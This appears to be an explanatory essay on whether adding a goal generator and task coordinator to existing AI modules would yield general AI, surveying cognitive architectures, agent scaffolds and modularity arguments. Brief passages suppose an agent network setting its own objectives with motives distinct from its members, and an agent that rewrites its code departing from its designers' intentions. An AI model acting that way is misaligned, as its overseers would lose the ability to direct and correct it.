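# Whether a general AI needs only a goal generator and a task coordinator added to existing perception and reasoning modules

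## The claim and what its terms mean

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, including work its makers never built it for. One old idea is to build it by joining existing systems. Engineers already have separate systems that recognise objects, hold a conversation, work through a proof or move a robot's arm, so perhaps the hard parts exist and only need to be connected. In the strongest version of this idea, only two parts are missing, a task coordinator and a goal generator. The task coordinator, or orchestrator, splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to the existing systems, passes information between them and checks the results. The goal generator decides what the combined system will pursue when nobody has given it a goal.

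The claim is that adding a goal generator and a task coordinator to competent perception and reasoning modules is sufficient to make a general AI. This goes well beyond saying that coordinators are useful, or that every general AI will have one. If a laboratory built general AI through end-to-end training, which means training one system on the final result instead of building and training its parts separately, that would show the listed parts are unnecessary, but they might still be sufficient. Finding that a third addition is needed would seriously undermine the claim, as would finding that the existing modules are less competent than they looked once other systems have to rely on them.

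### How high the bar stands

People disagree about how to define AGI, and the strength of the two-part claim depends on the definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, call AGI hypothetical and define it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In the same month, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Johnson, in the University of California's account of that essay, describes their standard as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real strength in each. They do not require a body, nor do they require perfection or universal mastery, since no individual person has either.

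A third standard requires AGI to learn continuously. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applies this third standard and disagreed, because current models stop learning when their training ends. When Thompson was planning a home server, for example, Anthropic's model Claude kept recommending that he wait for memory prices to fall, because its knowledge ended in January and prices had risen a lot since then.

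If Chen and colleagues are right, the two-part claim is moot, because general AI needed no additions. If AGI must learn continuously by definition, the claim is false unless the modules already learn or one of the additions provides learning. The claim is an open question only under the definition in between, which requires general AI to do nearly all mental work, including unfamiliar work. Although that definition doesn't mention learning, the work itself may require it, since much mental work consists of getting better at a job over months.

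### Models, agents and the code around them

A module is a part with its own job that exchanges only limited inputs and outputs with the other parts. A chess engine is a clear example because it takes in a position, returns a move, and exchanges nothing else. Language models fit this definition less well. A language model is a neural network that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce more text, such as an answer, a plan or a computer program. Many of these models now handle more than text. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-5, a single model that processes text, images and audio.

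That blurs the initial division into separate systems for seeing, speaking and reasoning. Nobody can identify a narrow channel inside such a network where seeing ends and reasoning begins. A "module" in a modern assembly is often an entire language model with a role and a few tools, and several modules may be copies of the same model.

A language model on its own answers and stops. To make it act over many steps, engineers run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a speed test on a slow web page. Ordinary program code carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to propose the next step. A model run this way, with tools and memory, is a language-model agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the surrounding code into a harness, which translates between the model's text and real actions, and a scaffold, which gives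 access to tools and services. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. This wider sense is more convenient here, so "scaffold" will mean all the ordinary code that supplies a model's loop, tools and memory.

A coordinator can therefore be an existing kind of system, such as a fixed program that always sends the same tasks to the same places or a language model instructed to delegate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already lists delegating tasks to other agents among the ordinary things an AI agent does. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls a harness and scaffold around a model "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. Believers in the two-part claim can accept this because they assume the modules are already competent. Still, a coordinator's successes partly reflect the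 quality of the underlying model.

### Three things "goal generation" can mean

An AI system running a corner shop might be told to restock whatever runs low. When milk is down to six cartons, the system compares suppliers, places an order and books a delivery. Each of these steps is a subgoal, chosen because it serves a goal the system was already given. Producing subgoals is a large part of what a task coordinator does when it splits a goal into tasks, so a goal generator that does only this is not an additional component.

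A self-chosen task is one that the system picks for itself within a broad mission or setting that people supplied. For example, suppose the shop owner's instruction is loosened to "run the shop well". The system sees a rush of customers before seven in the morning in the till records and decides to try selling hot breakfasts, which the owner never mentioned. The border with subgoals is blurry, since breakfasts serve the mission too. The difference is how much the instruction leaves open. "Restock whatever runs low" settles almost everything, while "run the shop well" allows for breakfasts, longer hours, a new sign or leaving things alone, and the system can't choose between them by working backwards from the mission. It has to notice an opportunity nobody pointed out, guess what it is worth and let others go.

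Then a supermarket chain offers to buy the shop. The price is good, but the assistant who has worked there for twenty years would lose the job, and the street would lose a place to meet. Deciding whether to sell requires deciding whether the shop is there for the money, the neighbours or the livelihoods. That choice sets a final aim, which is pursued for its own sake and gives tasks and subgoals their purpose. Sales figures can inform the choice but don't settle it, and there is no higher instruction to derive it from.

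Whether the two-part claim holds depends heavily on which of these its supporters mean. Agents already produce subgoals routinely. Bengio and colleagues describe them as pursuing goals that users often specify in plain language, which leaves the agent to work out the steps. A goal generator would have a distinct job in self-chosen tasks, and a general AI would plausibly need one there, because a great deal of human work, from research to management, starts with a vague brief.

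It is harder to say whether a general AI needs final aims of its own. A hired manager can leave them to the owner and still do nearly all the mental work of running the shop, so a general AI could perhaps take its final aims from people. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues do not count autonomy as a contribution to intelligence. Thompson, who rejects their verdict on AGI, thinks that AI lacks volition and a moral sense and that both come from humans, but bases the case against calling Astra AGI on learning. So although the two sides disagree about whether AGI exists, neither makes having its own final aims a condition of it. An AI that took its aims from people would still have to understand them, because its instructions would not cover every case. Similarly, a manager who receives the supermarket's offer while the owner is unreachable needs at least a good grasp of what the owner cares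 about.

### The claim in its published versions

Hardly anyone has defended the exact claim that a goal generator and a task coordinator are the only missing parts. Published versions differ on how many parts are missing, how much the coordinator does, and where the goals come from.

The simplest version of the claim, current by 2023, takes the business firm as its model. A company acts as a unit even though its people have different jobs and aims, and a manager AI would similarly contract out each task to a specialist AI. For example, a chatbot that makes illegal chess moves could pass the position to a chess engine and relay the reply instead of learning chess. Supporters expected such combinations to outperform general-purpose systems in the near term, and thought the first systems to look like AGI might well be built this way. The general-purpose models released since have seriously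 challenged the near-term forecast. In this version, the manager only coordinates tasks and receives its orders from outside.

Another proposal from 2023 starts from human psychology and lists more missing parts. It likens a language model to a person with superb automatic command of language who lacks four other things: goal-directedness, executive function (the ability to steer and check one's own thinking), episodic memory (the recall of particular past events) and sensory processing. On this view, the four additions strengthen each other. For example, executive function lets the system notice that an online order has failed, and episodic memory lets it recall how a similar failure ended last time. The user still supplies the top goal and the system makes subgoals, so this is goal generation in its most modest sense.

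Memory has since moved up that list. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent with a worker who cannot form memories. Supervisors can write ever more detailed instructions for such a worker, but doing so is maddening. An ordinary employee who hears once that two fields on a form tend to get swapped will watch for it from then on. Herd adds that if an agent has used a lot of computation to work something out, nobody wants it to repeat the work. A coordinator could pass a note about the two fields to the right module every time, but the system would first have to store that note, and lasting skill may require more than stored notes.

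A third version, from an engineering outlook, comes closest to naming a goal generator. In this version, search, rules, neural networks and statistics are all usable components, but integrating them is not enough because two components are still undeveloped. The system must detect objects and processes unlike anything in its training and form new concepts for them. It must also form its own intentions from its mission and the present situation, which a car's navigation system doesn't need to do because the driver types in the destination. To form intentions, the system would reduce the situation to a few overall measures, such as the level of danger, the speed of change and the resources left, and use them to guide its choices, much as feelings guide an animal's. People still supply the mission, so the system generates only the tasks within it. The missing concept-former is neither a coordinator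 nor a goal generator, so this version directly contradicts the claim that the two additions suffice.

Chang goes the other way and asks for a single addition. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, treats the language model as a vast store of patterns and argues that the main bottleneck is a layer that decides which patterns to use. The lowest level of that layer supplies the model with cues, and Chang scores how firmly a set of cues takes hold:

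S = ρ − d − γ log k

The term ρ measures how strongly the cues call up the intended pattern, d measures how unstable the result is under small changes, k is the number of cues, and γ is the penalty for adding more. The model follows the intended rule when that rule's score exceeds the score of its habit from training. In one test, Chang gave leading models two worked examples in which the minus sign meant addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7). Every model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3". A few well-placed cues can evidently override extensive training, but this test gives little evidence for the much broader claim that a system for placing cues would enable a model to do nearly all human work.

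Chang's layer also has three higher levels, which check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of commitments across episodes, and decide when to assert, revise or refuse. Other writers list much of this separately as memory and self-monitoring. For example, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts forming goals under reasoning and planning, and lists perception, memory, self-monitoring, action and learning as separate components. Someone who says only a coordinator is missing can therefore have nearly the same machine in mind as someone who says half a dozen things are missing. It is more useful to debate what the extra parts must do and whether anyone can build them.

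AI designs seldom give purpose its own module. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one that does, ReSynth, which keeps reasoning, purpose and memory in separate modules and treats the separation as necessary. Older cognitive architectures, meaning designs for a whole mind built from parts, tended to let the reasoning machinery handle goals as well. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes the weaker claim that a society of specialists may show many of the useful properties people expect from AGI if it covers enough fields, settles conflicts between its members and passes structured information among them. Those conditions are demanding, and meeting them would still achieve less than general AI.

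### General AI that nobody assembled

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a version that, unlike those above, has no designer. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, is that general capability may first appear in a network of agents that hand work to one another, none of which is general. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

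Such networks are supposed to grow for economic reasons. A top model costs too much for most jobs, so buyers settle for cheaper ones that are good enough, and many specialized agents emerge to meet that demand. Shared communication standards let agents find and use tools and each other. General capability could come quickly if connecting agents costs almost nothing, but if it stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. The change might be gradual, or a better orchestrator might bring it about suddenly. It might even happen without a central orchestrator, as agents buy the skills they lack. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy, and the task coordinator would be something like a market.

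Tomašev and colleagues leave unsettled where the network's goals would come from. They describe a mature network as one in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". People would then do much of the coordinator's job, and the network would serve their needs. Elsewhere they allow that humans might do only narrow tasks while the network sets the objectives, and they suggest that a group of agents may have motives distinct from those of its members. The first kind of network would be little evidence of whether machines can supply the two missing parts. The second would have a goal generator that nobody built, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how it would work.

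The paper argues that safety researchers should take the scenario seriously, and for that purpose the scenario only needs to be plausible. The financial report example is weak support for the two-part claim because it shows pooled skill on one job, and the dispute is about whether that skill would extend to nearly all mental work. The paper does propose a test for success, which is whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

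### What would count for and against

That test is a good start, but it would have to be stricter to show whether the two additions are enough. A convincing demonstration would add a coordinator and a goal generator to existing modules, leave those modules unchanged, and give the system a broad mission in fields for which nobody had prepared it. The system would have to keep up with capable people for weeks. The experimenters could not intervene, since a person who picks the promising projects or throws out the bad runs is doing the job of the goal generator or the coordinator. Removing each addition in turn would then show whether the system needed it.

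Several results would count against the claim. If one strong model did as well as the whole assembly on the same computing budget, the coordinator would be contributing little. If assemblies kept failing in the same way whichever coordinator ran them, the problem would probably lie in the modules or in a missing component, such as lasting memory. And if performance improved only after engineers trained the parts together, the parts would not have been enough without that training.

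Each kind of available evidence has limits. Theory can show what information must be lost when modules communicate through a narrow channel, but only for simplified machines. Controlled experiments can isolate what a coordinator adds, but usually on tasks far narrower than the claim covers. Working systems handle a broader range of tasks, but it is often hard to tell how much their builders contributed. Capability tests measure performance, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", because benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict usefulness in the real world. Expert forecasts can account for obstacles that no test has measured, but forecasters mostly answer questions about when general AI will arrive and seldom about which parts it still lacks.

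## Existing designs for a mind built from parts

Researchers were designing cognitive architectures decades before language models existed. Each architecture specifies what stays the same across tasks, such as the memories, the connections between parts and the procedure for choosing the next step. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) wrote in *Soar* that the ultimate goal of their work was to provide the foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour.

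These designs are a useful check on the two-part claim because they have to be complete. Someone adding a coordinator to existing systems can assume that those systems already contain everything else, but the designer of a whole agent has to specify where its goals come from, what decides which part acts next, and what other parts it needs. None of the best-known designs consists of just perception, reasoning, a coordinator and a goal generator, which is some evidence against the claim.

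### How Soar chooses its next step

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. A Soar agent has a working memory, which holds what it currently perceives, what it is trying to do and what it has worked out so far. Most of its skill consists of if-then rules that respond to what is in that memory. The agent acts by choosing operators, which can be internal, such as adding two numbers, or external, such as closing a gripper. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that different rules propose, evaluate and apply each operator.

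Suppose a Soar agent controls a robot arm in front of three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The arm can only move a block with nothing on top of it.

The cycle starts when information from the camera enters working memory. Rules then propose every operator that fits the situation. B and C are free, so the rules propose three: move C to the table, move C onto B, and move B onto C. Evaluation rules can rank one operator above another, reject one, or attach a number for the reward the agent expects. A fixed decision procedure, the same in every Soar agent, uses these preferences to select one operator. The rules for applying that operator then produce a motor command, the arm moves, and the cycle begins again.

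But if nobody has written an evaluation rule for this arrangement of blocks, the agent has three proposals and no grounds for choosing, which Soar treats as an impasse. It creates a substate, which Soar's developers have also called a subgoal, as a temporary workspace for finding the missing preference. The same cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying runs inside the substate, where the agent can look ahead by imagining each move. Moving C to the table leads to the finished tower in three moves. Moving C onto B takes four, because C has to come off again. Moving B onto C takes five, because it buries A under both of the other blocks. The substate returns a preference for moving C to the table, and Soar then deletes the workspace.

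The agent may now reach a second impasse, because it has chosen a move but has no rule that turns "move C to the table" directly into motor commands. In a new substate, it proposes smaller operators for picking up and putting down, which break down further into moving the hand and opening or closing the gripper. A third kind of impasse occurs when no rule proposes an operator, and the agent has to come up with a new one.

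Soar also learns from impasses. When a substate produces a result, a mechanism called chunking finds the facts in the original situation that the result depended on and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions. The next time the agent meets the same arrangement, the rule will make it prefer moving C, so it won't need to look ahead.

Soar has no planner or manager module, because planning and dividing up tasks both come out of the way it handles impasses. This works only if the agent has rules that propose something sensible in the substate. Without them, it would detect an impasse but be unable to resolve it. The general machinery for coordination is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the knowledge it uses. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a coordinator, but it also suggests that a coordinator will not make up for knowledge the other parts lack.

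Soar constantly produces subgoals, but a programmer or instructor has to give it its top-level goals. It has no built-in reward, so rules have to define success, for example by creating a reward when a robot picks up the right object. One experimental version generated reward internally, using automatic judgements of the agent's situation similar to those some psychologists think underlie emotion. Laird considers this promising but unfinished.

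### ACT-R and the field's shared list

The other long-lived architecture, ACT-R, is used mainly to model how people think. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two is how they organise working memory. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of facts. There are buffers for perception, movement and items fetched from long-term memory. A goal buffer holds the current goal, and an imaginal buffer holds work in progress.

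Suppose an ACT-R model is adding 27 and 15. The goal buffer holds the task, and a rule requests the sum of 7 and 5 from memory. When 12 arrives in the retrieval buffer, another rule records the 2 and the 1 to carry. Only one rule fires at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. If several rules match, ACT-R picks one according to how well it fits and how useful it has been.

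These buffers are the kind of narrow channel that makes something a module in the strict sense, but they leave an ACT-R agent so little room for intermediate results that it must keep storing them in long-term memory and retrieving them. Developers of agents for real-world tasks often add special buffers to get around this. Laird also finds planning and subgoals harder to achieve in ACT-R than in Soar. A coordinator that gets only a little information about what each part is doing has less to base its decisions on.

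ACT-R's goal buffer stores a goal but does not generate one. Laird points out a related difficulty with both architectures, which is that rules are a convenient way to compute reward, but a novel task may need new ones. An agent facing such a task could therefore be unable to tell whether it was succeeding, even if it had been given a goal.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what such architectures have in common. Their model, now known as the Common Model of Cognition, has five main parts: perception, movement, working memory, a procedural memory for skills, and a declarative memory for facts and experiences. The last two are long-term memories, and both change through learning. Goals are part of the contents of working memory, and complex thought comes from long sequences of simple cycles, with no extra modules for planning, language or thinking about one's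 own thinking.

The organisers of the *2017 Symposium* on the model, at the University of Southern California's ICT, expected the model to be incomplete in significant ways. They explained that a part's absence often meant only that researchers had not yet agreed about it. The lack of a source of goals therefore does not show that researchers think a general agent can do without one. The symposium papers also covered motivation. AAAI's collection of them, *A Standard Model of the Mind*, includes a "General Model of Human Motivation and Goal Ranking" and a paper titled "A Standard Model of the Mind Needs a Body".

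The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned the standard of evidence behind the claim that designs were converging. One reason for caution is that the three researchers who proposed the model had all helped build the architectures it drew on, so the agreement among those architectures was hardly independent evidence.

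Other designs coordinate their parts differently. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) catalogues ten older architectures by mechanism. In Hearsay-II, specialist programs post partial guesses on a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler chooses which specialist contributes next. In LIDA, groups of small processes compete for a limited workspace, and the architecture broadcasts the winner's contents to the rest of the system. In BDI (belief, desire, intention), an agent commits to some of its desires and keeps those commitments until a specified condition makes it reconsider, which protects it from drifting off its goal or replanning forever. Choosing a goal and sticking to it are evidently separate jobs, and the two-part claim leaves open whether the goal generator or the task coordinator is responsible for the second.

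### LeCun's design: a configurator and a cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, comes much closer to including both supposedly missing modules, the goal generator and the task coordinator. It describes an agent with six parts. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. A world model predicts how that state would change, including after an action the agent might take. A cost module scores states by how bad they are for the agent. An actor searches for actions that lead to low costs, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other five parts for the task at hand.

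To plan, the actor first suggests a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores them. The actor then revises the sequence to reduce the total cost, and repeats this until it has a good plan. It carries out the first action or first few actions, looks at the result and plans again. The cost of a state *s* has two components:

C(s) = [u₁I₁(s) + u₂I₂(s) + …] + [v₁T₁(s) + v₂T₂(s) + …]

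Each I is an intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and learning cannot change. One might represent damage to the robot and another a low battery. Each T is a trained estimate of future intrinsic costs, so the agent can rate a situation as bad before any harm occurs. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets it direct the agent towards different subgoals at different times.

The agent's final aims therefore come from the cost module, but only because people built them into it. The agent can find new ways to keep its battery charged, but it can't decide that something else matters more than all its built-in costs. The configurator is even less complete. LeCun left open how it would learn to split a complex task into subgoals that the agent could manage, which is the main job of a task coordinator. He also regarded the world model, one of the supposedly available modules, as arguably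 the main obstacle to progress.

Work since then has concentrated on perception and the world model. LeCun's preferred training method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), teaches a network to predict an abstract summary of missing information, such as the hidden part of a video, instead of every pixel. In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta used it to build V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It planned a robot arm's movements by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing those that brought the scene closest to a picture of the goal. People supplied the goal picture and, for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, pictures of the steps in between, so they did the work of both the configurator and the cost module.

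Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 experiment in which Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a language model 16 times more data-efficient by adding a JEPA-style constraint during training. This improves one component. The two projects support LeCun's ideas about how to train a predictive network, but they provide little evidence about whether the six modules would work together as a general agent.

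### The older ideas applied to language models

Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths applied the older designs to language-model agents in their 2023 paper *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, usually known as CoALA. A rule in an architecture like Soar takes in symbols that match its conditions and produces new ones. A language model does something similar, but it assigns probabilities to many continuations instead of giving a fixed result. The control structures that made collections of rules useful might therefore help to organise a language model.

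A CoALA agent has a working memory and three long-term memories, for experiences, facts and skills. The skills are partly in the language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and partly in the code around it. The agent can act on the outside world, or act internally by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. In each decision cycle, much as in Soar, it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. For example, an agent ordering milk for a shop might list three suppliers, score each on price and delivery time, place the order with the best one, and record afterwards that the delivery was late.

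CoALA is mainly a way of describing agents, and it makes their omissions easy to see. ReAct, an influential 2022 method for alternating reasoning with action, proposes an action and takes it without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, generates several lines of reasoning, scores them and selects among them, but has no long-term memory. CoALA has no separate module for goals, and the agents it describes mostly receive their tasks from people. CoALA gives learning a prominent place, but warns that an agent that rewrites its own code could introduce bugs or depart from its designers' intentions.

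By July 2026 language-model agents had acquired many more of the older architectures' mechanisms. Fan and Lan compared the ten older architectures with eight general systems for running agents and 42 more specialised ones. They graded how deeply each mechanism had carried over, with the lowest grade for a mere resemblance and the highest for a mechanism that changes its own future behaviour with experience. They found substantial versions of adaptive memory, recovery from failure, team selection and skill learning. Modern developers seem to have reinvented many of these independently.

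They did not find certain combinations of these mechanisms. None of the systems they reviewed fully reproduced Soar's sequence of identifying the type of impasse, working on it in an isolated workspace and turning the solution into a lasting rule. None combined a persistent intention with a procedure for reconsidering it and the ability to change methods midway. They also found no system that connected an agent's uncertainty to how much computation it uses and when it stops.

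Fan and Lan don't claim that filling these gaps would improve performance, and nobody had independently repeated their grading when they published it. Still, their review suggests that adding a coordinator is a bigger job than it first appears. Handing out tasks is the easy part to copy, but in Soar the same process also identifies why a task failed and learns from the repair. A coordinator modelled on it would therefore have to include some of the learning that should already exist if the two-part claim is right.

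### Purpose as a separate module

ReSynth, a 2026 proposal that separates purpose from reasoning and memory, starts from the problem of systematicity, the philosophers' term for the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The basic design of a neural network doesn't guarantee this ability. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1997 that a language of symbols doesn't guarantee it either, since a machine could have all the right symbols and still lack the program to combine them to form the second thought.

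ReSynth's reasoning module, the Intellect, has two operations. Decomposition takes something the system has observed, P, together with a scope, E, which specifies what to attend to, and extracts a set of constraints:

δ(P, E) = {c₁, c₂, …, cₙ}

Recomposition takes some of those constraints and generates every arrangement that satisfies them, including arrangements the system has never seen. The purpose module, called the Identity, supplies the scope. The Intellect would examine a sentence for constraints on grammar under one Identity and for constraints on what the words refer to under another. The memory module records which constraints and operations the system has used before.

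Separating goals from reasoning is attractive because engineers could replace the system's purpose without disturbing its reasoning or knowledge. In a neural network, training to change what the system pursues can also change what it knows. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* criticises the older architectures on similar grounds, because Soar's reasoning process generates its stack of goals and ACT-R's goal buffer belongs to the same rule system that does the reasoning. This description is fair for subgoals, which ought to come from reasoning, but Soar's top-level goals already come from outside the reasoning process.

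The formal argument does not show that purpose needs its own module. It derives systematicity from the fact that each operation can always take the other's output as its input, which would be true whichever part of the system chose the scope. Elsewhere the paper credits the Identity with making systematic thought necessary, which is hard to reconcile with this derivation. The paper also cites the 16-fold gain in data efficiency as support for giving a system direction, but the constraint in that experiment was a geometric restriction on the network's internal states and had nothing to do with what the system should pursue.

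ReSynth is still a concept and has not been tested experimentally, and a fuller account of its Identity is still to come. Separating purpose from reasoning might make a system's aims easier to inspect and replace, but so far the Identity's drives are built in, and the proposal doesn't explain how a system would form new ones.

### What the designs have in common, and what they leave open

| Design | Where goals come from | What coordinates | Other main parts |
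|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | People supply top-level goals; impasses produce subgoals | A fixed decision procedure, guided by rules | Perception, movement, working memory, three long-term memories, several kinds of learning |
| ACT-R | The modeller supplies the task; a buffer holds the current goal | One rule at a time, chosen by fit and past usefulness | Perception, movement, long-term memory, learning |
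| Common Model | Left open; goals sit in working memory | A repeated cycle that selects one action | Perception, movement, two long-term memories, learning |
| LeCun's design | Engineers fix the intrinsic costs | The configurator | Perception, world model, actor, short-term memory, trained cost estimates |
| CoALA | Mostly the user | A cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and acting | Language model, working memory, three long-term memories, learning |
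| ReSynth | A replaceable Identity with built-in drives | The Identity directs the other modules | Reasoning, active and passive memory |

Every design has some form of coordination, but only LeCun's and ReSynth's have a separate module for it. None explains how an agent would acquire new final aims. All six include memory, and most also include learning during use. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts a list of twelve requirements for a general architecture with a similar emphasis. Two of the twelve concern learning, and none requires the agent to generate its own goals. Most of these designers treat the ability to learn as necessary for a general system, but allow its aims to come from people.

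A design can show that a division of labour is consistent, meaning that every part has a job, every input has a source, and no two parts rely on each other to solve the same unsolved problem. This is useful because it can reveal what is missing. Writing out all six modules in LeCun's paper made it plain that nobody knew how the configurator would learn to divide up tasks.

An agent's architecture doesn't determine how well its parts work. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) compares an architecture to the plan of a car assembly line, which requires the axle to be mounted before the wheels but doesn't specify whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts. An architecture likewise specifies which modules exist and how they connect, but not the methods inside them, so two agents with the same architecture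 could differ enormously in ability.

Soar offers better evidence than a diagram because people have built agents with it for about forty years. These agents have controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some have run for 30 days without interruption. Laird checked Soar against a list of abilities that a human-like agent should have and rated eight as present, five as partly present and two, a sense of self and a stock of common-sense knowledge, as absent. Laird still felt that essential elements were missing, and suspected that the ratings were too generous because an ability shown in a few tasks may not be broad enough for all of them. Adams and colleagues pass on a similar warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for general AI may not be extendable to the rest without losing the ones it already meets.

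The Soar agent Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals and legal moves, from spoken or written instruction. Without close human guidance, though, it can't get very far, because it doesn't form new abstract concepts or operators by itself. Language models now supply much of the common-sense knowledge and fluent language that Soar lacked, which makes an assembly of parts more promising than it was when Laird made that assessment. Rosie's dependence on its instructor is harder to reconcile with the claim that a general AI needs only a goal generator and a task coordinator. Rosie already had a way to divide up tasks, and its instructor gave it goals, yet it still needed that instructor to learn anything substantially new.

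## Arguments for and against dividing general intelligence into modules

Soar, ACT-R and similar designs divide the mind into parts, and their designers mostly assumed this was possible. The claim that existing modules need only a goal generator and a task coordinator rests on the same assumption. The coordinator's job is manageable if general intelligence splits into specialists that need to exchange only small messages. Otherwise, the coordinator will have to do much of the thinking itself.

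### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the classic argument for modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. A phone call destroys only the unit Hora is working on.

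If each added part carries a 1% chance of an interruption, Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to build 111 units per watch, but completes each with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. His estimate leaves out the time Hora spends on units completed without interruption. Including it cuts the ratio to about 2,000, which would still put Tempus out of business.

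Simon argues that complex things arise quickly only if they can be built from stable intermediate forms, and that things built this way have parts within parts. Most existing complex things should therefore have this structure. They also tend to be nearly decomposable, with strong interactions within a part and weak ones between parts. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its average temperature matters to the others. If minds are like this, a coordinator could manage with a brief summary from each module.

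The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes a similar argument about the human mind by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. He argues that complex organisms can evolve only if natural selection can change their parts separately, so the mind probably consists of separable parts too. Critics reply that evolution can't easily change many traits separately. The number of lungs, for example, is hard to change because the mechanisms that produce two lungs also make the rest of the body symmetrical.

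Simon's argument also leaves open whether intelligence is nearly decomposable. Simon admitted that we might fail to notice complex systems without this structure because we couldn't understand them. One of Simon's own examples, the economy, contains an exception. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and general reasoning could be a similar exception. The two-part claim faces a further problem because Hora designed every unit to fit that watch, while engineers who join an existing speech system to an existing chess engine are using units that other people designed for other purposes.

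### Minsky's society without a manager

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence must come from the organisation of parts that aren't themselves intelligent. If an explanation of the mind includes an intelligent part, such as an inner executive, that part still needs explaining. In one of Minsky's examples, a child's ability to build towers comes from simpler agents that find a block, get it and put it in place, none of which has a concept of a tower.

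This is a good reason to think that some organisation of simple parts can be intelligent, but engineers can't learn from it which organisation would work or whether they already have the right parts. It also creates a dilemma for the claim that only a goal generator and a task coordinator are missing. If the coordinator is a capable language model, it closely resembles the inner executive that Minsky wanted to avoid, and much of the system's intelligence may be inside it. If the coordinator is simple, the connections among the modules have to supply whatever intelligence the modules lack.

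*Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* proposes to avoid the dilemma by making the central executive only a statistical procedure. It would combine the outputs of specialised modules using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a belief when new evidence arrives. But the theorem applies only once something has listed the possible explanations and estimated how likely the evidence would be under each. If a shop's takings fall and the listed explanations are a faulty till and a dishonest employee, the theorem can show which is more probable, but it can't add a third, such as a festival drawing customers away.

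### The engineering case for specialists

Dividing the work lets engineers build, test and replace one part without retraining everything, and reuse specialist models that others have already paid to develop. Specialists can also be much smaller. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* cites research from Amazon in which a model with 350 million parameters beat one with 175 billion at using software tools. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, are also making parts easier to join. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much for general capability as improvements in the agents' skills.

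Separate parts can also check each other. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Earlier models had independent hardware switches that prevented this, but the Therac-25's designers left them out and relied on the same software to run the machine and keep it safe.

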